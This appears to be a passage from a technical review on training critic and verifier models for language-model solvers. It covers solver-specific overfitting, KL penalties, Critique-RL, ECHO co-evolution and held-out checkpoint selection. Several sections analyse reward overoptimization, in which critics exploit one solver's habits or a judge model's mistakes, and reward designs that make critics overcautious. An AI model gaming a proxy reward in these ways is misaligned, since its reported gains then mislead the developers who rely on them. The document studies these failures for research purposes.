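*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) is more encouraging. It describes advisors trained to comment on each query, with GPT-4o mini receiving the advice. On the Review Length task, one of these advisors raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average reward from 0.433 to 0.836. On a translation task, another raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's score from 40.2 to 45.1. But the study reports that an advisor helps most with the model it trained with.

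To measure the curve for a critic, an experimenter would save checkpoints throughout training and run the solver swap on each one, with several held-out solvers. The experimenter should choose the best checkpoint on one set of problems and measure its lead on another. Otherwise, the highest of many noisy scores will look like a peak even if the true curve is flat.

### Where the comparisons fail

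Training pushes a policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates, because those outputs earn more reward. GPT-4o, the fixed solver in CTRL, was not trained against the critic, so the errors the critic misses are no more common in its programs than they would otherwise be. Changing the solver should therefore do less damage than training a policy against the critic would.

Repeated revision brings back some of this pressure, because CTRL's loop stops when the critic labels a program "Correct". Suppose a critic wrongly accepts 10% of wrong programs, and a solver produces a new wrong program in each of five rounds. If the verdicts are independent, the critic has a 41% chance of accepting one of them. Training the solver on revisions that the critic approves would add to the pressure.

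The second comparison has a different weakness, because Gao and colleagues' proxy could be wrong about an answer, whereas CTRL's tests run the revised program, so a rise in reward means that more programs pass. To the extent that the tests are thorough, a developer who uses only Qwen2.5-Coder loses nothing when the critic exploits that model's habits. The reward becomes a proxy only when the developer also wants something else, such as critiques that help other solvers or explanations that people can trust. Where a language model scores the revisions, as in Kim and colleagues' work, the critic can also exploit the judge, which is ordinary overoptimization.

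In Aouad and colleagues' theory, more comparisons bring the proxy closer to the gold model. A held-out solver is also not a gold standard that the training solver approximates, so more training problems give a critic a better estimate of what works with the training solver without making that solver more like the held-out one. The published formulas therefore can't predict where a held-out solver's gain would peak.

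### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Xie and colleagues use a KL penalty against overoptimization, which limits how far the critic can move from its reference copy. In the invented example above, a penalty that held the critic at $d=2.5$ would give the held-out solver its best result, but it would halve the training solver's gain, from 15 points at $d=5$ to 7.5.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. This suggests that the penalty works like early stopping, although they warn that the finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If the same holds for critics, a penalty helps a held-out solver only when training would otherwise have gone past the peak. Finding that peak requires the missing checkpoint measurements.

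A penalty can also be too strong. In Ackermann and colleagues' comparison, most of the improvement came from letting the policy move away from its original reference point.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Learning to find more bugs and learning to trigger one solver's habits both increase divergence, and a narrow habit can increase it only slightly. Suppose the reference critic recommends a complete rewrite in 1% of its critiques. A divergence of 1 is enough to raise that share to about 36%, and a divergence of $\log 100\approx4.6$ is enough to raise it to 100%. By the best-of-$n$ formula, picking the best of 1,000 answers produces a larger divergence than that.

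Finally, a penalty that keeps a critic close to its reference preserves the reference's faults. CTRL's critic had already learned from Qwen2.5-Coder's programs in its supervised stage, so a reference copied after that stage would keep any habits the critic had picked up there. The penalty also doesn't expose the critic to errors that its training solver never makes.

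## Training methods that reduce dependence on one solver

A KL penalty limits how far a critic moves from its starting model but doesn't change what it learns from. Other methods change the answers the critic trains on, the reward, or how the final model is chosen. Most of them address only some of the three ways a critic comes to depend on one solver: it gets no practice on some errors, it learns signs of failure that hold only for that solver, and it fits its advice to one reviser.

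### More varied sources of error

Training on answers from several models exposes a critic to errors that a single solver never makes, and makes cues that work for only one solver less rewarding. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested this in *Divergent Paths* with a model that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. The predictor writes no feedback, so the results concern only its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones.

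The agents used software tools over many steps. A frozen text encoder turned each action, and each response from the environment, into a vector, and a small transformer combined the vectors from a whole attempt into a single vector $z$. To judge an attempt, the predictor needs a few labelled attempts at the same task. It averages the vectors of the successes into a prototype $c_1$ and those of the failures into $c_0$, then compares distances:

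$$
P(\text{success})=\frac{e^{-\|z-c_1\|}}{e^{-\|z-c_1\|}+e^{-\|z-c_0\|}}.
$$

An attempt at distance 1 from the success prototype and 2 from the failure prototype gets a probability of 73%.

Gill and colleagues used attempts by three models on benchmarks of customer service, function calling and clinical diagnosis. They tested the predictor on new tasks, with four labelled successes and four labelled failures for each. The table gives its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is chance).

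| Trained on attempts by | Tested on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested on Qwen3-Next-80B | Tested on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| Both models other than the one tested | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.837 |
| All three | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.863 |

When tested on a model left out of training, the predictor averaged 0.795 after training on one model and 0.835 after training on two. It averaged about 0.86 when the training data included the tested model, so adding the second model closed about three fifths of the gap. Always using the better of the two single-model predictors would have averaged 0.807, so some of the improvement came from no longer depending on a single, possibly unsuitable source. Training on both models still beat the better single-model predictor in all three cases.

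Gill and colleagues attribute the improvement to model diversity alone, because all three models attempted the same tasks. However, they trained only on tasks where a model had at least eight successes and eight failures, and those tasks differed between models. For function calling, GPT-5-mini had 36 such tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 93, so adding DeepSeek also added at least 57 tasks. Training only on tasks that met this threshold for every model would isolate the effect of diversity.

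A smaller experiment with one random seed included the untrained predictor as a baseline. Training on Qwen3-Next-80B's customer-service attempts raised AUROC from 0.826 to 0.906 on that model's new tasks, and from 0.830 to 0.886 on the other two models' attempts. The gains were 0.080 and 0.056, a transfer gap of −0.024, so most of what the predictor learned from one model carried over to the others. On the other two benchmarks, training lowered AUROC from 0.740 to 0.687. In the main experiment, adding more models did not fix this failure on new subjects.

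A critic might transfer less well than this predictor, whose input includes the agent's actions and their results but not its reasoning, and so contains less of each model's phrasing. The predictor also uses labelled attempts by the new model, which a critic normally doesn't have. Labelling eight attempts per task takes little effort where a program can grade them, but much more where people must do it.

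#### Manufactured errors

A developer with only one solver can create variety by altering its answers. For their test-writing verifier, Mohsin and colleagues altered the solver's patches using both fixed rules and a separate frozen model. The rules cover set categories, such as boundaries, values and control flow, while a model can also write a patch based on a plausible misreading of the problem. Most of the resulting gain in detection carried over to other generators' errors.

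The training also rewards individual assertions for catching faults that others miss. The assertions that catch a fault split a fixed amount of credit equally, so an assertion gets all of it if no others catch the fault and a quarter if three others do. This discourages the verifier from writing many versions of the same check.

This variety has a computing cost, because the training system generates the model-written faults during each run and the benchmark's tests must label every one. It also gives limited assurance. If a test catches all of $M$ independently drawn faults, then with 95% confidence the share of such faults that it would miss is at most

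$$
1-0.05^{1/M}.
$$

The limit is 31% for eight faults, and getting it below 5% takes 59 faults. It applies only to faults from the same source, so the test could miss a larger share of a new solver's errors.

The predictor and the verifier in these studies don't give advice, so neither study addresses advice fitted to one reviser. A critic could learn more widely useful advice if its reward were the average over several revisers. With four revisers, a critique that works only because of one solver's habits would earn at most a quarter of the full reward. At eight critiques per answer, using four revisers would take 32 revisions instead of eight. RCO's critics, which were trained with four Llama models, come closest to this approach, but there is no single-solver version to compare them with.

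### What theory guarantees for several generators

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves results about verifiers that check a solution one step at a time. It separates soundness mistakes, where the verifier accepts a wrong step, from completeness mistakes, where the verifier rejects a correct one.

One result assumes a set of generators in which, at every step of a solution, at least one has a probability of at least $\alpha$ of writing a correct continuation. If $\alpha=0.5$ and a solution has ten steps, a single generator may get the whole solution right only 0.1% of the time. With a verifier, the system can retry each step until an attempt passes. If the verifier made no mistakes, ten rounds of attempts per step would leave less than a 1% chance of getting stuck.

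A learned verifier does make mistakes, so the theorem bounds their effect. Let $\gamma$ be the share of problems on which the generators meet the condition, and let $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_c$ be error rates derived from the verifier's soundness and completeness mistakes. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over training,

$$
P(\text{wrong solution})\le\varepsilon_s,\qquad P(\text{no solution})\le(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon_c+\varepsilon_s+\delta .
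$$

The theorem covers solvers that are present in both training and use. It therefore supports training a verifier on every solver whose outputs it will check, but doesn't guarantee anything for a solver left out of training.

A second result limits the number of mistakes a verifier can make on any sequence of solutions, whoever wrote them, as long as an expert corrects it after each mistake. In the simplest case, the learner starts with a finite set of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and follows the majority vote. Each correction eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so a learner that starts with 1,024 can make at most ten mistakes. If it must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject whenever any remaining candidate rejects, and it may make up to 1,023 mistakes. Allowing it to accept one wrong step lowers the limit to 44.

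Suppose the learner follows the majority vote and makes three of its ten possible mistakes on solver A's answers. Up to 128 candidates remain, so it could make seven more mistakes when solver B replaces solver A. The fewer kinds of error solver A makes, the more the learner may still have to discover. If the expert stops correcting it after training, the ten-mistake limit no longer applies, and the verifier could repeat one mistake on every answer by solver B.

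Balcan and colleagues also assume that one candidate is perfect, whereas Ackermann and colleagues, in their earlier argument for importance-weighted retraining, assume that no available model fits the true preferences exactly. If no available critic is perfect either, a critic may keep making mistakes even with continued correction.

Expert corrections take the most effort, since the expert has to find the first faulty step in each solution. If a problem has only a few correct solutions and someone has listed them all, a program can label the steps instead by checking whether each one continues a listed solution.

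### A direct reward for correct verdicts

Critique-RL trains a critic to judge answers before it trains the critic to improve them. Xi and colleagues adopted this approach after their critics became either too cautious or too eager when the reward depended only on revisions. Two of the rewards they tried show why. The first, $r_{\text{refine}}$, is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise. The second favours corrections:

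$$
r_{\text{correction}}=
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if a wrong answer becomes right},\\
0.2 & \text{if a right answer stays right},\\
0 & \text{if the revised answer is wrong}.
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose a critic believes that an answer has probability $p$ of being right. If it urges a change, the solver repairs a wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$. If it approves the answer, nothing changes. Urging a change then earns more when

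$$
\text{under } r_{\text{refine}}:\ p<\frac{r}{r+h},\qquad
\text{under } r_{\text{correction}}:\ p<\frac{r}{r+0.2h}.
$$

With invented rates of $r=0.2$ and $h=0.4$, the thresholds are 33% and 71%. Qwen2.5-3B, the solver in these experiments, gets 66% of GSM8K problems right on its first attempt. A critic that couldn't tell the solver's right answers from its wrong ones would do best to approve every answer under $r_{\text{refine}}$ and to challenge every answer under $r_{\text{correction}}$.

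Xi and colleagues also tried rewarding the change in correctness from the first answer to the second, but this also produced overcautious critics. For any given first answer, this reward differs from $r_{\text{refine}}$ only by a constant, so the two rank critiques identically.

#### The two stages

In Stage I, the critic judges each step and then the final answer. It gets a reward $r_{\text{dis}}$ of 1 if its final verdict matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The solver doesn't revise anything, so this stage takes less compute per critique than training on revisions.

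Stage II adds the reward for successful revisions but keeps the reward for correct verdicts. In the notation used earlier, where $Q_\theta$ is the critic, it maximises

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{refine}}+\beta_1 r_{\text{dis}}\big]-\beta_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_\theta,Q_{\text{I}}),
$$

where $Q_{\text{I}}$ is the critic at the end of Stage I. The KL penalty therefore holds the critic close to a version that has already learned to judge answers, whereas a penalty tied to the supervised critic would pull it back towards poorer judgement.

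Xi and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure their effects. The table gives results with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Critic training | MATH: accuracy after revision | MATH: verdict accuracy | AQuA: accuracy after revision | AQuA: verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| Stage I only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
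| Stage II only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both, without the verdict reward and KL penalty in Stage II | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Both in full | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

Rewarding only revisions in Stage II undid some of the learning from Stage I. On AQuA, verdict accuracy fell from 68.2% after Stage I to 61.6%, slightly below the supervised critic. A direct verdict reward also seems to matter more than having two stages, because training with only Stage II, which includes that reward, raised verdict accuracy on MATH to 79.7%. Each stage takes 500 training steps, so longer training may explain some of the full method's lead over the single-stage versions.

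#### Why accurate verdicts may not transfer

The verdict reward makes the critic less dependent on one reviser, because part of the critic's reward no longer depends on how the solver uses its advice. But every answer still comes from the training solver, so the verdict reward doesn't give the critic practice with errors it hasn't seen or stop it from relying on signs of failure specific to that solver.

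The solver's usual accuracy is one such sign. If a solver's answers are right with frequency $a$, a critic gets the most verdicts right by approving an answer when the evidence favours correctness by more than $(1-a)/a$ to 1. Qwen2.5-7B's first answers are right between 46% and 76% of the time on the test problems from the three datasets used in training, so the threshold ranges from 1.19 down to 0.32.

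DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answers 21.6% of TheoremQA questions correctly, so the right threshold there is 3.6. A critic calibrated to Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy would approve too many answers, which is consistent with the many errors the Critique-RL critic missed in that test. On MATH-500, the right threshold for the same solver is 0.18, much closer to the training range, and the critic judged 93% of answers correctly. On TheoremQA, the subject changed as well as the solver, so the solver's accuracy may not be the main cause of the missed errors.

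Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers would stop a critic from exploiting the solver's average accuracy. Gill and colleagues train their predictor this way, with as many successes as failures in every batch. But balancing the answers wouldn't stop the critic from relying on phrasing or add kinds of error missing from the training data.

Critique-RL needs an answer key. For summarization, which has none, Xi and colleagues used a reward model's score instead. The critic predicts this score on a ten-point scale, and its reward falls as the prediction gets further from it. Training reduced the critic's average error from 2.77 to 0.98 points. However, a critic trained this way can also learn the reward model's mistakes.

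### Updating the critic as its solver learns

A critic can also become poorly matched to its own training solver as that solver keeps learning. Li and colleagues' method, ECHO (Evolving Critic for Hindsight-Guided Optimization), trains the two together. For each task, the solver makes an attempt and a reward function scores it. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight diagnoses, and the solver tries again with each one. GRPO then updates both models. Because the critic is given the score, it gets little practice at judging whether an attempt succeeded, so the method mainly addresses changes in the solver's errors and in the advice it needs.

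If the first attempt scores $s_o$ and the next scores $s_r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

$$
g=\ln\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}.
$$

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. This gives the critic a stronger incentive to find small faults once the solver is nearly right.

Training on the live interaction has a theoretical justification. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, and then often proposes one particular wrong step. A perfect verifier never triggers this behaviour, so recordings of one contain no examples of it. With $m$ training sessions and a class of verifiers of VC dimension $d$ (a measure of complexity), a learner trained only on such recordings must either reject correct steps at a constant rate or accept wrong ones at a rate of at least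 order $d/m$. A learner trained on the consequences of its own verdicts can reduce wrong acceptances to about $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors, with wrong rejections at about $d/m$.

The same could happen with critics, since a false alarm may cause a solver to make mistakes that never appear in its first answers. CTRL's training objective covers only first answers, although its critic also reviews revised programs when the loop runs for several rounds.

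#### The frozen-critic test

Li and colleagues compared ECHO with a version that kept the critic frozen and with ordinary GRPO training without a critic. They used four environments: online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions by searching (DeepSearch).

| Solver | Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
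|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | ECHO with frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECHO with frozen critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECHO | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 | 79.0 |

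Freezing the critic lowered the score in every environment, by an average of 8.3 points with Qwen3-4B and 6.0 with Qwen2.5-7B. (The paper gives 9.25 for Qwen3-4B, which doesn't match its individual scores.) The frozen critic's averages are slightly below those of GRPO, but only because of its SciWorld scores. In five of the six comparisons outside SciWorld, the frozen critic did better than no critic.

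Li and colleagues attribute the losses to staleness, meaning that the solver's typical failures change while the critic's feedback does not. To track those failures, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late training, then plotted the diagnoses by similarity. The clusters moved substantially in WebShop and DeepSearch but partly overlapped in ALFWorld and SciWorld. Yet the largest loss with both solvers was in SciWorld, at 14.3 and 13.4 points, whereas the largest losses should have been in WebShop and DeepSearch if this drift were the main cause. SciWorld gives a failing score for completing a main step out of order, so bad advice may lower scores more there.

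The frozen critic also appears to have been frozen from the start of the run, before any critic training. If so, the comparison combines the benefit of training a critic at all with the benefit of keeping it up to date. Training the critic for half the run and then freezing it would separate the two.

The training curves for Qwen3-4B provide better evidence of staleness, at least in WebShop. There the version with the frozen critic did well early on, then slowed and fell behind ECHO. If the frozen critic were simply worse, that version would probably have lagged from the beginning. But the solver may also have become more capable than the critic, which began as the same model. That would be a gap in ability rather than a poor fit to the solver's current errors. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, ECHO stayed close to GRPO at first and pulled ahead only in the middle and later stages of training. In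 DeepSearch its advantage appeared early, perhaps because the critic quickly corrected formatting errors.

#### Separating the solver's gain from the critic's

When a solver and a critic learn together, most of the improvement can come from training the solver. Qwen3-4B averaged 7.8 before training, 70.6 after GRPO and 77.9 after ECHO, so the critic contributed at most a small part of the total gain.

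Kim and colleagues' co-evolving TAISCORE critic helped raise Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 72.33 to 76.72, a gain of 4.39 points. But DPO training with a matched critic that was not updated afterwards had already raised the score to 75.96. Co-evolution added the other 0.76 points, which include the effect of training the solver further. Isolating the effect of updating the critic requires a comparison run with equally long solver training in which the first critic stays fixed.

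Updating the critic takes compute throughout training. Li and colleagues used sixteen H20 GPUs, generated eight critiques and eight new attempts for every task, and updated both models. A critic tied to one solver should also be compared with training that solver directly. On MATH, Xi and colleagues report 58.40% accuracy with a Critique-RL critic and a fixed Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 56.52% for SCoRe, which trains the model to correct its own answers. A separate critic can also be used with other solvers, but one closely matched to a single solver may lose that advantage.

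#### Matched to a changing solver

Co-evolution can keep a critic useful to its own solver without making it useful to others. The critic sees some variety across the solver's successive versions, but they all come from the same model and may share blind spots and ways of responding to advice. The critic may also lose skills that its solver no longer needs. For instance, if the solver stops making arithmetic errors, training no longer rewards the critic for finding them, even though a weaker solver might still need that help.

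In ECHO, Li and colleagues trained one critic alongside Qwen3-4B and another alongside Qwen2.5-7B. Swapping the two critics would be a simple test of how much each depends on the solver it was trained with. Lanctot and colleagues measured overfitting in a similar way, by pairing agents from separate training runs. Pairing a final critic with an early version of its solver would show whether the critic has kept its earlier skills.

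### Choosing checkpoints with a held-out solver

A developer can also leave the training unchanged and keep the checkpoint that most helps a held-out solver. This avoids the later, more specialised checkpoints if the held-out solver's gain peaks while the training solver's gain is still rising, as would be expected by analogy with reward-model overoptimization. Testing with the held-out solver covers both verdicts and revisions, so it can detect harm from all three sources of dependence.

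Neither Xi and colleagues nor Gill and colleagues report using a held-out solver to select checkpoints. Xi and colleagues report the best results from up to 500 steps in each stage. If they chose those results by performance with the training solver, the choice itself would favour critics that fit that solver. Gill and colleagues trained every predictor for a fixed 10,000 episodes and did not select checkpoints.

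The method needs at least two held-out solvers, one to choose the checkpoint and another for the final test, with separate problems for each step. Otherwise the selection bias noted earlier would inflate the result. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1 point, the best score would be about 1.5 points too high on average.

Testing ten checkpoints with three solvers on 500 problems takes 15,000 critiques and as many revisions. The solvers need to write their first answers only once, because every checkpoint can review the same ones. The developer can also select only from critics that training has already produced. If the training solver never makes a certain kind of error, no checkpoint will have been trained to find it, and the developer would have to add answers from other solvers to the training data.
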